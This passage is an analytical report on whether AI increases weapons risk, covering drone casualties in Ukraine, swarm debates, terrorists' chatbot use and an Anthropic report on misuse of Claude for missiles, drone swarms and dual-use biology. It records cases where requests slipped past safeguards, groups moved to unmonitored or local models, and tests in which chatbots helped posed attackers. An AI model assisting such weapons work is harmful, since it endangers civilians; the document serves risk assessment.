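Few of those drones are autonomous. Under remote control, a pilot steers the drone by live video all the way to the target. Automated guidance takes over the last stretch after the pilot has chosen a target, and a fully autonomous weapon would find, choose and attack a target by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its industry made nearly two million drones of all kinds. The share has probably grown since, but the public casualty figures don't separate the three kinds of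 control, so they mostly reflect what human pilots can do.

Evidence about full autonomy is even thinner. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself.

### Casualties and hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian casualties in September and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for a similar share,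 60–70%, of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

The casualty figures come from one side in a war, but the ministry says that a government technology agency checks a video of each hit. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says that his pilots count only verified losses and that the real toll is therefore higher, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*. However, units have an incentive to overcount, because they earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and equipment. The count could also be too high because a video may not show how badly a hit hurt someone, and two drones may hit the same soldier. It isn't clear whether undercounting or overcounting is the larger error.

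Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says that drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This doesn't contradict the 70% figure, which measures casualties rather than strikes. If both figures were right and covered the same fighting, the other 5% of strikes would cause 30% of the casualties, or about eight times as many per strike as drones do. The figures are too loosely defined to trust that ratio, but it makes sense that other weapons would cause more casualties per strike, because a small drone usually hits one person or one vehicle, while artillery and bombs can hit a whole group.

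Drones make up for this in quantity. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million a year. At that rate, Ukraine would have built about 11 drones for every Russian casualty it says drones caused in 2026. The ratio is rough because many drones scout or attack equipment, and output has probably increased. Still, it shows the casualties come from a very large number of separate attacks, most of which hurt few people or none.

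Bondar also made the best-known estimate of what automated guidance adds. She reported that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% reached them. Depending on which figures one compares, guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1.75 to 8.

Nobody has published a controlled comparison. Units may save guided drones for easier targets or give them to their best pilots, and companies selling the software have a reason to quote high numbers. But even a doubling would be a large improvement at a single stage. For conventional weapons, this is better evidence than any simulated test that AI helps with delivery, because it comes from real drones and targets.

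### Civilians, and the deadliest single attacks

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. These drones caused about a quarter of the civilian casualties the mission recorded in 2025. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians near the Dnipro river amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

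Keeping a person in control of a drone does not protect civilians if that person wants to kill them. The commission found that the attackers had deliberately targeted civilians, including people in ambulances and private cars, and most of these deaths did not come from poor aim. The mission's head has pointed out that the cameras on short-range drones should let operators tell civilians from soldiers.

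Long-range drones can do more damage in one strike, but most of them don't kill anybody. According to Ukraine's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026), Russia attacked civilian infrastructure with about 55,000 drones and nearly 2,000 missiles in 2025. The UN mission attributed 682 civilian deaths that year to long-range drones and missiles, or roughly one death for every 80 weapons. Russia aimed many of these weapons at the power system, and Ukraine stopped most of the drones before they arrived. The ratio therefore doesn't show what the same number of drones would do if an attacker aimed them all at people.

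A few drone attacks have killed dozens of people or more, which average figures don't show. Some of the deadliest on record happened in Sudan, where both sides in the civil war fly foreign-made drones.

| Attack | Weapon | Attacker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalogi, Sudan, December 2025 | Drones, in repeated strikes | The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, according to the army | 114 |
| Homs, Syria, October 2023 | Drones | Unknown; the government blamed armed groups | At least 89 |
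| Nice, France, July 2016 | Truck | One man | 86 |
| Tudun Biri, Nigeria, December 2023 | Military drone | The Nigerian army, by mistake | At least 85 |
| El Fasher, Sudan, September 2025 | Drone | The Rapid Support Forces, according to the army | More than 70 |
| Tokyo, Japan, March 1995 | Sarin | Aum Shinrikyo | 14 |

The count for Kalogi comes from the World Health Organization, which said the strikes hit a kindergarten and a hospital and that 63 of the dead were children. Each of the four drone attacks killed far more people than Aum's sarin attack, though the sarin injured many more.

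Drones can therefore cause mass casualties in a single attack without any new or unusual agent. None of these attacks is known to have needed AI, and the truck in Nice killed about as many people as the drones in Homs. The table is better evidence that conventional attacks can be very deadly than that drones or AI make them so.

### Chemical agents used from drones

Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas and other toxic chemicals against its soldiers, sometimes from drones. This is the closest thing to a real case of an attacker with both a working chemical agent and a good way to deliver it.

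Ukraine's count of such incidents was more than 6,900 in February 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations*, and has since doubled to about 14,000. Troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of those, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Known deaths are far fewer. In July 2025, when the count was about 9,000, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, linked at least three deaths to the chemicals, according to The Star's *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025).

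Not all of these were drone attacks. According to Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW, the type of munition is unspecified in the large majority of cases, so nobody outside the Ukrainian government can say how many involved a drone.

The OPCW, which administers the treaty banning chemical weapons, has confirmed much less than Ukraine alleges. After three OPCW visits to the country, the organization's designated laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front. Police may use CS against rioters, but the treaty bans it as a method of warfare. The third set of samples included the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. The OPCW did not say who was responsible, as the Arms Control Association notes in *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

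In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of a September 2024 tear-gas incident, the first to link the gas to Russia's military. The OPCW confirmed that the report's method met its technical standards (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*), which is not a finding that Russia was responsible. Russia's envoy says the report depends on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent from the First World War. The Kremlin denies this.

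Better delivery of a weak agent produces many small attacks. If Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, thousands of deliveries of tear gas have directly killed very few people. By September 2025, after more than 10,950 incidents, 2,862 Ukrainian soldiers had sought medical care for symptoms of exposure. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway injured about twice as many people in one morning without drones, largely because it used sarin, which is far more lethal than tear gas.

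This doesn't show that delivery is unimportant, however. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW said the chemical was used "not necessarily for mass casualties" but to force soldiers out of protected positions, where conventional weapons can hit them. The direct deaths therefore understate the harm and don't show that the attacks failed. The targets were also soldiers, some of whom had gas masks and training. The record covers frequent delivery of a weak agent, so it can't show how much harm the same delivery would do with a lethal one, which is where better delivery would matter most.

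### Drones in the hands of armed groups

The Islamic State was the first non-state group to use armed drones on a large scale. Hamas and Hezbollah, the latter with help from Iran, had flown drones earlier, but mainly for scouting and publicity. The Islamic State bought commercial drones and used them first to scout and film, then to attack. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that the group had up to 70 drones in the air within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul, and that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped that day.

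The group had advantages that most terrorists lack. It ran its drone programme through a central committee for military manufacturing, bought parts through front companies and held territory where it could practise. The drones were useful on the battlefield and in propaganda, but the group's car bombs and gunmen killed far more people.

Other groups copied these methods without improving on them much. Islamic State and al-Qaeda affiliates in Africa have used drones mostly to watch security forces, direct fire and make propaganda. Hamas attacked Israeli surveillance posts with small drones on 7 October 2023, but its gunmen did most of the killing that day. The Houthis in Yemen have gone further, with long-range drones, but they control a large territory and receive Iranian support. If an armed group carried out the Homs attack, it is the clearest sign that such groups can cause mass casualties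 with drones, though the suspects held territory in a country at war.

The war in Ukraine could end this lull. Researchers who study terrorists' use of drones expect groups to learn from the war's large coordinated attacks, small fast drones and long-range strikes, and many of the parts are commercially available. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations say the gap between the drone threat and the response to it is still "significant" (quoted in Semafor, *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, 2026).

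*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) argues that AI will matter to small groups because it lets them hit chosen targets from a distance, not because it lets them kill on a catastrophic scale. Terrorists often care less than armies do about a weapon missing or hitting the wrong people, so cheap open-weight models that are too unreliable for an army may be good enough for them. Brian Fishman, who once led research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later ran Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects such attacks within a few years.

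Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI firms, and he discloses this commercial interest. He also concedes that, judging by Ukraine and the Middle East, autonomous attack is not yet fully developed. His argument supports the critics who want more attention to delivery, but it gives little reason to think that drones will help a small group kill thousands.

### Would a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

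Some researchers think that full autonomy would change this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill students and politicians. His central argument is that autonomy would remove the limit that the number of pilots puts on the size of an attack. Launching a thousand remotely controlled drones at once takes about a thousand pilots, but if the drones steer themselves and choose their own targets, one person can launch as many as he can obtain.

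Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism, reached a similar conclusion in *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (2021). He argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms, like traditional weapons of mass destruction, could do mass harm and would lack the human control needed to keep them from harming civilians.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, had already objected to the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that the basic technology existed and that terrorists could attack with a few homemade drones. But he thought the film's mass attacks depended on four doubtful assumptions: governments would mass-produce drones for mass killing, there would be no good defence, governments couldn't keep the weapons from terrorists, and terrorists could launch large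 coordinated attacks.

Russell and three colleagues replied in 2018 that existing defences were inadequate and that it would be hard to stop mass-produced weapons from spreading. Events since then have weakened some of Scharre's objections more than others.

He was too confident about mass production, since Ukraine and Russia now make small attack drones by the million. Both countries build them to kill soldiers, and human pilots fly most of them, but the factories to mass-produce them exist. Defences help but don't stop every drone. Ukraine shoots down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, but its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, calls the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

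Scharre's objection to the last assumption has held up best. No terrorist group has launched anything like the film's attack, and even armies have barely begun to use swarms. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software to coordinate groups of drones more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and at most eight, and that people still made the decision to strike. Those numbers may be higher by now, but eight drones are far fewer than thousands. Russia sends many drones at once, which is different from having them coordinate and pick targets themselves.

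Part of the dispute is about what counts as a mass-casualty weapon. A UN definition from 1948 covers atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. A swarm of ten drones would not meet that standard, but a swarm of 100,000 that reliably found people might. Drone swarms therefore can't be classed as mass-casualty weapons simply because they are swarms, since it depends on how many drones get through and how many people each one kills.

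Kallenborn's second property, a lack of human control, seems less important for terrorism than for war. It matters a great deal to an army that wants to spare civilians, but less when the attacker wants to kill them. In the attacks on civilians near the Dnipro, pilots were in full control of the drones. Russell's argument about scale is stronger, because it would apply to any attacker with enough drones.

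### From armies to small groups

Ukraine's drone pilots work inside an organisation that no terrorist cell could reproduce, with factories, imported parts, training schools, repair workshops and a shared system for locating the enemy. A pilot who misses can also study the video and try again the same day, while a terrorist who practises openly risks arrest. That whole organisation produced the 302,000 casualties, so the figure does not measure what someone could do with a drone but without that support.

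Ukrainian and Russian soldiers spread out, hide, jam radio signals and shoot at drones, which lowers the hit rate. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) also describes the interceptor drones Ukraine has developed against Russia's long-range attacks. Most civilians elsewhere have none of this protection. Hit rates from the front may therefore understate how often a small group would hit an undefended target, even though total casualties overstate the harm it could do.

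The same difference affects how much AI would add. Automated guidance is so valuable in Ukraine partly because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. Without jamming, pilots lose fewer drones, so software has less to improve. In attacks on a peaceful city, the uplift would probably be smaller than Bondar's jump from 10–20% to 70–80%, even if the risk were high.

Full autonomy would help a small group more than automated guidance does, since five people can't fly a hundred drones by hand. But autonomy removes only the shortage of pilots. The group would still have to obtain the drones and explosives, get them working and store them without anyone noticing, all of which gets harder as the number of drones grows. The Islamic State needed a territory and a supply network to keep dozens of drones flying. A small group seeking a swarm large enough to count as a mass-casualty weapon might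 therefore fail at acquisition or production, well before delivery.

An attack with one or two drones would avoid most of those difficulties, but it would usually kill few people, and a group willing to settle for that already has guns and vehicles. In such a case, AI mainly adds distance, since the attacker no longer has to be near the victims or expect to die. That could lead more people to try, because plotters who would never carry out a suicide attack might be willing to attack from several kilometres away. Casualty figures from Ukraine cannot show how many such plotters there are.

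## What has recorded misuse of AI shown?

AI companies can see some of what would-be attackers ask for by examining their conversations. The fullest public account is the threat report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, the same day as its targeting and drone tests. It covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Because it includes both conventional weapons and biology, with the same provider and period for each, it is the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison.

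Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new rather than typical. The weapons and biology cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos ones.

| | Conventional weapons | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Six: three in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen | Five, in countries Anthropic does not name |
| Who used Claude | Engineers, defence researchers, freelancers, a purchasing manager | Working scientists |
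| Purpose | Mostly military | Unclear |
| Help sought | Software, technical documents, purchasing, intelligence summaries | Grant applications, study planning, data analysis, design software |
| Furthest point known | A rocket test that apparently failed | Research under way, no known weapon |

### Weapons software

The cell in Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude in place of software engineers, running several copies at once and giving each a job, such as writing or reviewing code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. The company doesn't name the group, but Volz, in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, takes it to be the Houthis.

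The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. Their quick return to Claude may matter more than the failure. A model that helps explain a failed test could shorten the trial and error that Danzig's team thought so important, although the cell still needed a rocket and somewhere to fire it.

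In Russia, a small team of apparent freelancers set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of attack drones that would choose targets and detonate without a person's approval. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any swarm flew. The team claimed to have government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. This is the closest recorded case to the autonomous swarms Stuart Russell warned about, but the team was far from having enough working drones for his argument about scale to apply.

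The other two development cases were in China. One user drafted a specification for a system to intercept torpedoes and a proposal of more than 200 pages. Another built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In the last two cases, which involved no weapons software, a Russian purchasing manager looked for goods with both civilian and military uses, and a Chinese defence writer compiled public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers.

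All four development cases involved people who already had expertise and access to hardware. Anthropic says Claude sped up their work but does not estimate how long they would have taken without it, so the size of the uplift is unknown. The cases are evidence that AI can save skilled people a lot of labour, but they provide very little evidence about how much it helps novices.

The six cases are also at least as much about designing conventional weapons as about delivering them. Guidance code helps a weapon reach its target, but writing the code is research and development, and buying parts is acquisition. Nobody in these cases is known to have used Claude during an attack.

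### Biological research

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. Three of the cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins, and all involved work that could serve medicine as well as weapons.

In one case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mainly clerical. "Clerical" understates the help, which included ideas for studies and how to design them.

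In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The safeguards did not block it. They also did not block most of the work in the two toxin cases, which Anthropic says was by design because its filters are meant to keep novices from making known weapons and can't reliably identify an expert's intentions. In the remaining case, the filters blocked the first requests, but the research continued and Claude later helped edit written results.

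Speeding up a grant application may bring in money sooner, but the laboratory work still has to be done. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that states of concern have significant research with both peaceful and military uses, and that their scientists want American models. It says they are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made possible. A separate 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

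Some press coverage was more alarming than Anthropic's own account. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described the 35 efforts as having "potentially concerning activity" without mentioning that most were ordinary. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic does not claim.

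Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read it early and saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to develop pathogens. But Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the research planned for a military institute, one of the most worrying cases, was meant for a weapon.

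Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying it is "not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. He would want to know about the scientists' publications, funding and institutions, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. The scientists hid their identities, which can be a sign of a weapons programme but can also mean that they wanted the best tools for their careers and lived in a country where Claude is unavailable.

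On the published facts, Koblentz has the better argument. Weber may know more than he can say, but nothing in the five cases identifies a weapons developer. Even a full account of what the scientists believed might not settle the question, because, as Anthropic points out, most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet Biopreparat thought their work was basic or defensive science.

Outsiders can't check the cases, because the details they would need could also expose the scientists to harm. According to WDBO, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and catching dangerous users may look good to investors. But the company also disclosed that its product had helped a missile programme, which is bad publicity.

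### Extremists and lone attackers

Much of the debate is about terrorists and lone attackers, but few of the people in the eleven cases resemble them. Evidence on such attackers comes from police, courts and researchers, and it is patchier.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) uses a database of plots and attacks in which people used AI for operational planning. The plotters used it to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to produce images of the attack they planned, and to refine their tactics in conversation. The number of such cases rose notably in 2025. Some of the increase probably reflects the spread of chatbots, since more plotters would use them even if they gave no advantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which draws on the same research, reports that evidence of AI improving the outcome of any attack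 is still limited.

In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police called it the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Brobst's article in Breaking Defense. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists questions he asked, which were fairly basic ones about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. A search engine could probably have answered many of them, so the case is better evidence that he used ChatGPT than that it made him more capable of carrying out the attack.

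Another attacker, Jaswant Singh Chail, seems to have used a chatbot for company. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and a British court later convicted him of treason. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with the chatbot, which he regarded as his girlfriend. If such conversations encourage people to attack, AI raises the number of attempts without making anyone more skilled.

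The most detailed evidence on an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and published the results in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the group used chatbots to plan attacks, make more powerful explosives, maintain weapons and keep its operations secret. Islamic State liaisons trained its commanders, and both of its factions set up AI units. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told AFP terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought.

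Some of this help was with delivery. Fighters asked how to use captured weapons, improve explosives carried by drones and plan raids, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. One former member recalled that the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle.

Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But one faction used AI to work out how to copy a film stunt and jump motorcycles over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The advice didn't give most of them the physical skill they needed, and many of the novices in the laboratory trial had the same problem.

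Juelich's interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram used AI and of what its members wanted from it. They are weaker evidence that its attacks became deadlier, because they rest on former members' memories and there is no comparison with similar attacks planned without AI. Juelich describes the group's use as still conventional. Some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, which she takes as a warning about chemical and biological ones.

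If AI did help terrorists carry out conventional attacks, the effect would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that the cumulative effect could be devastating. He compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI turned even a few attacks like San Bernardino into attacks like Paris, many more people would die. But the Paris attackers also had an organisation behind them, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

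Attackers seem to have plenty of AI systems that will answer them. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes another test, in which researchers posed as people planning violence and eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Acting on the answers is harder. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that somebody still has to get the materials, build the weapon and use it without being caught.

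### Comparing the two kinds of misuse

Taken at face value, Anthropic's cases suggest that misuse for conventional weapons is further along than misuse for biological weapons. People with clear military aims built software with Claude, and one group fired a rocket. In the biology cases, nobody has shown that the users wanted to make a weapon. This supports the critics who want developers to pay more attention to conventional weapons, but it doesn't show that AI adds more risk with conventional weapons than with biological ones.

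The biological and conventional cases met different standards. A biological case only had to involve work that could support a weapon, while the conventional cases mostly involved people whom Anthropic could tie to weapons work or military customers, even when they tried to hide it. If Anthropic had also required a clear weapons purpose in biology, it might have had no biological cases. Counting all conventional work that could support a weapon would have meant including hobbyists who write autopilots for their drones.

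AI providers can also judge the progress of a software project much better than that of a biological one. A user pastes in code, runs a simulation and asks about the errors, so the provider can follow much of the work. Anthropic learned about the failed rocket test because the cell came back for help. A biologist whose experiment succeeds has no need to tell a chatbot, and a few weeks of laboratory work may leave no trace in the conversation.

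A provider's findings also depend on where it looks. The 30-day search covered institutions linked to adversarial states, so it was unlikely to find a lone novice. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to stop people who openly say they want to cause harm, and it chose to report the subtler cases. The lack of novices among the five biology cases is therefore not evidence that novices aren't trying. Ordinary work can also hide a weapons project. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team did only routine freelance jobs.

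Stricter safeguards also affect what the recorded cases show. In one biology case, they limited a scientist to weak models, which reduced both the help the scientist received and the evidence of what a stronger model would have added. The Yemen cell got some of its requests past the safeguards. The difference between the two sets of cases may partly reflect how closely Anthropic guarded each subject, rather than what AI can do in it.

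Some misuse also happens outside the provider's view. The Yemen cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, and the Chinese developer of the air-defence software had a model running on an internal network. A surveillance system in Mali, described in the same report, ran on local models and so kept working after Anthropic banned the account behind it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. When Claude refused requests from one of the biology groups, the group took them to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered. If the people with the most to hide prefer systems that nobody monitors, many of the worst cases will be missing from a company's own records.

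The extremist cases are biased for a simpler reason. Terrorists mostly used guns and explosives before chatbots existed, so their questions to chatbots are mostly about these weapons. That would be true even if AI helped a rare plotter seeking a biological weapon far more than it helps the average bomber.

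## Does the answer depend on the weapon and the attacker?

Records of misuse can't show whether AI helps one kind of attacker more than another, partly because the rarest plots may never appear in them. Another approach is to ask people who know the weapons. Over a year, Bajema and Zarka reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and ran a survey, then held a workshop where experts from government, universities and industry tried to forecast the next five to ten years.

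The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, covering every stage from research to delivery. Respondents answered only the parts they knew about, so most core questions drew only 20 to 42 responses for nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 for biological and 17 to 34 for chemical. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka considered much of the writing on the subject speculative, so they deliberately favoured experts who advise governments. These experts are well informed, but they may share assumptions. The published summary describes agreement in words such as "most" and "strong consensus" instead of percentages, so a reader can't tell a narrow majority from a large one.

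### Help at both ends of the chain

The experts expected AI to help most near the beginning and end of the process. For biological weapons, they thought it most useful in early research. For chemical weapons, they pointed to acquisition and working out how to make an agent. Across all three types of weapon, they counted disinformation and help with planning an attack among the most immediate risks. Production and weaponisation remained hard. Weaponising a biological agent has few civilian parallels, so a model would have little data to learn from.

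The report's findings on biological production aren't entirely consistent. One part says AI has limited impact on scaling it up, while another says automation provides major uplift, especially to well-resourced actors. Both could be right if only well-equipped organisations can use the automation.

If the experts are right that the middle stages are hard, AI's help with the stages before and after them will add little risk until something makes the middle stages easier. Disinformation is a partial exception, because it could make a small attack more frightening without helping anyone complete production.

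Bajema and Zarka call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that people with some expertise gain more from it than novices. Many of their interviewees said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits this view, but the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues does not, since its novices improved fourfold. Bajema and Zarka's study came out in September 2025, so their interviewees were judging models that are now well over a year old. Bajema and Zarka also warned that robotics could let AI do more of the physical work.

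### Weapon by weapon

With a contagious agent, infected people do most of the delivery without knowing it. The attacker still has to start an outbreak, but the number of deaths then depends mainly on the agent and on how well society responds.

Righetti's estimates show how much this shifts the risk towards the earlier stages. He estimates that, without AI, about 1% of science and engineering graduates could make a suitable virus. About a third of those would get through the operation without being stopped, and about a fifth of their attacks would grow into an epidemic. Making production certain to succeed would therefore multiply the risk by about 100, compared with about 3 for the operation and 5 for the spread into an epidemic. These numbers are judgements, and the operational step covers more than delivery. But they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI to have as much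 room to add risk in delivery as in production.

Non-contagious biological agents harm only the people they reach, so delivery matters much more. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. He calculates that it would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people, to average more than 1,000 deaths a year.

A very large anthrax attack is the main exception. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that such an attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, as many as some pandemics. It would take about 20,000 times as much material as the 2001 letters contained, and the material would be difficult to weaponise. Righetti therefore thinks it is plausible only for a group with moderate resources. Such a group would need to succeed at production, weaponisation and delivery, and if it had help with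 one of them, it would still have to manage the other two.

Most plots involving toxins end much earlier. Peter Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel (2026) describes three jihadists who tried to make the poison ricin or gathered material for it, in Britain in 2003, Cologne in 2018 and the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025. None of them used it.

For chemical weapons, casualties again depend on how many people the attacker exposes, and the record suggests that many attacks fall short on this. New designs would add little for most attackers, because the known agents already work. Bajema and Zarka say this leaves little incentive to innovate. Hersman and Nelson add that making and using sarin involves entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus, so testing whether a model can help with one is a poor guide to whether it can help with the other.

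The obstacle to a nuclear weapon is fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. AI can't supply it, and processing it takes the resources of a state. The scientist who sketched a bomb for bin Laden did not bring him any closer to having one, and a better sketch from a chatbot wouldn't have either. Bajema and Zarka worry more about states that already have nuclear weapons and are introducing AI into early warning and targeting, where an error could escalate a crisis. That is a serious risk of mass casualties, but it has little to do with whether AI makes weapons easier to design or deliver.

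With conventional drones, the munition already exists and nearly everything depends on getting it to the target, but this isn't true of all conventional weapons. Brobst, in Breaking Defense, compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts 5 deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, because the Oklahoma City bombers built a far larger and more complex device. That is an advantage in design and production. For homemade bombs, then, more attention to conventional attacks may mean more attention to design and production, although people who call for it often talk as though it meant more attention to delivery.

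| Weapon | What mainly determines casualties | Hardest stage for most attackers | Value of better delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious agent | Spread from person to person | Production | Small once an outbreak starts |
| Non-contagious biological agent | How many people it reaches | Production, then weaponisation and delivery | Large, for those with a working agent |
| Chemical agent | Toxicity and how many people it reaches | Often the later stages | Large |
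| Nuclear weapon | The size of the explosion and where it happens | Acquiring fissile material | None without a bomb |
| Conventional drones | How many get through | Delivery, or acquisition for a large swarm | Large, but few deaths per drone |

### Attacker by attacker

Bajema and Zarka's experts expected novices to gain least from AI, but Righetti focuses on novices because he thinks they have the most to gain. He cites a 2024 assessment by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which put a novice's chance of succeeding with a pandemic agent at 0–5% and a highly skilled individual's at 55–75%. If those figures are right, help that guaranteed success would multiply a novice's chance by at least 20 and a highly skilled person's by less than two. The figures for skilled people may be too high, since Righetti himself estimates that only about 20% of people with a PhD in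 laboratory biology could make such a virus.

In his model, AI could also change who the likely attacker is. He counts roughly 150,000 such PhDs with the necessary resources, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million other people. Multiplying out his central estimates gives the PhDs about 70% of the risk without AI. In the scenario where AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, the PhDs' share falls below a fifth and the graduates' share rises above 60%. These shares are rough, because his rounded figures don't exactly reproduce his published totals. They also depend on the scenario's assumptions that another 10% of graduates could make the virus and that twice as large a share of them would try, though nobody has observed either change.

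The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bajema and Zarka's experts judged who can use AI's help, while Righetti asked what would happen if that help became good enough for novices to use. The laboratory trial suggests that it wasn't good enough in mid-2025. A lone novice who wants to kill people also has simpler options. On New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck, the same number as died from the Tokyo sarin attack.

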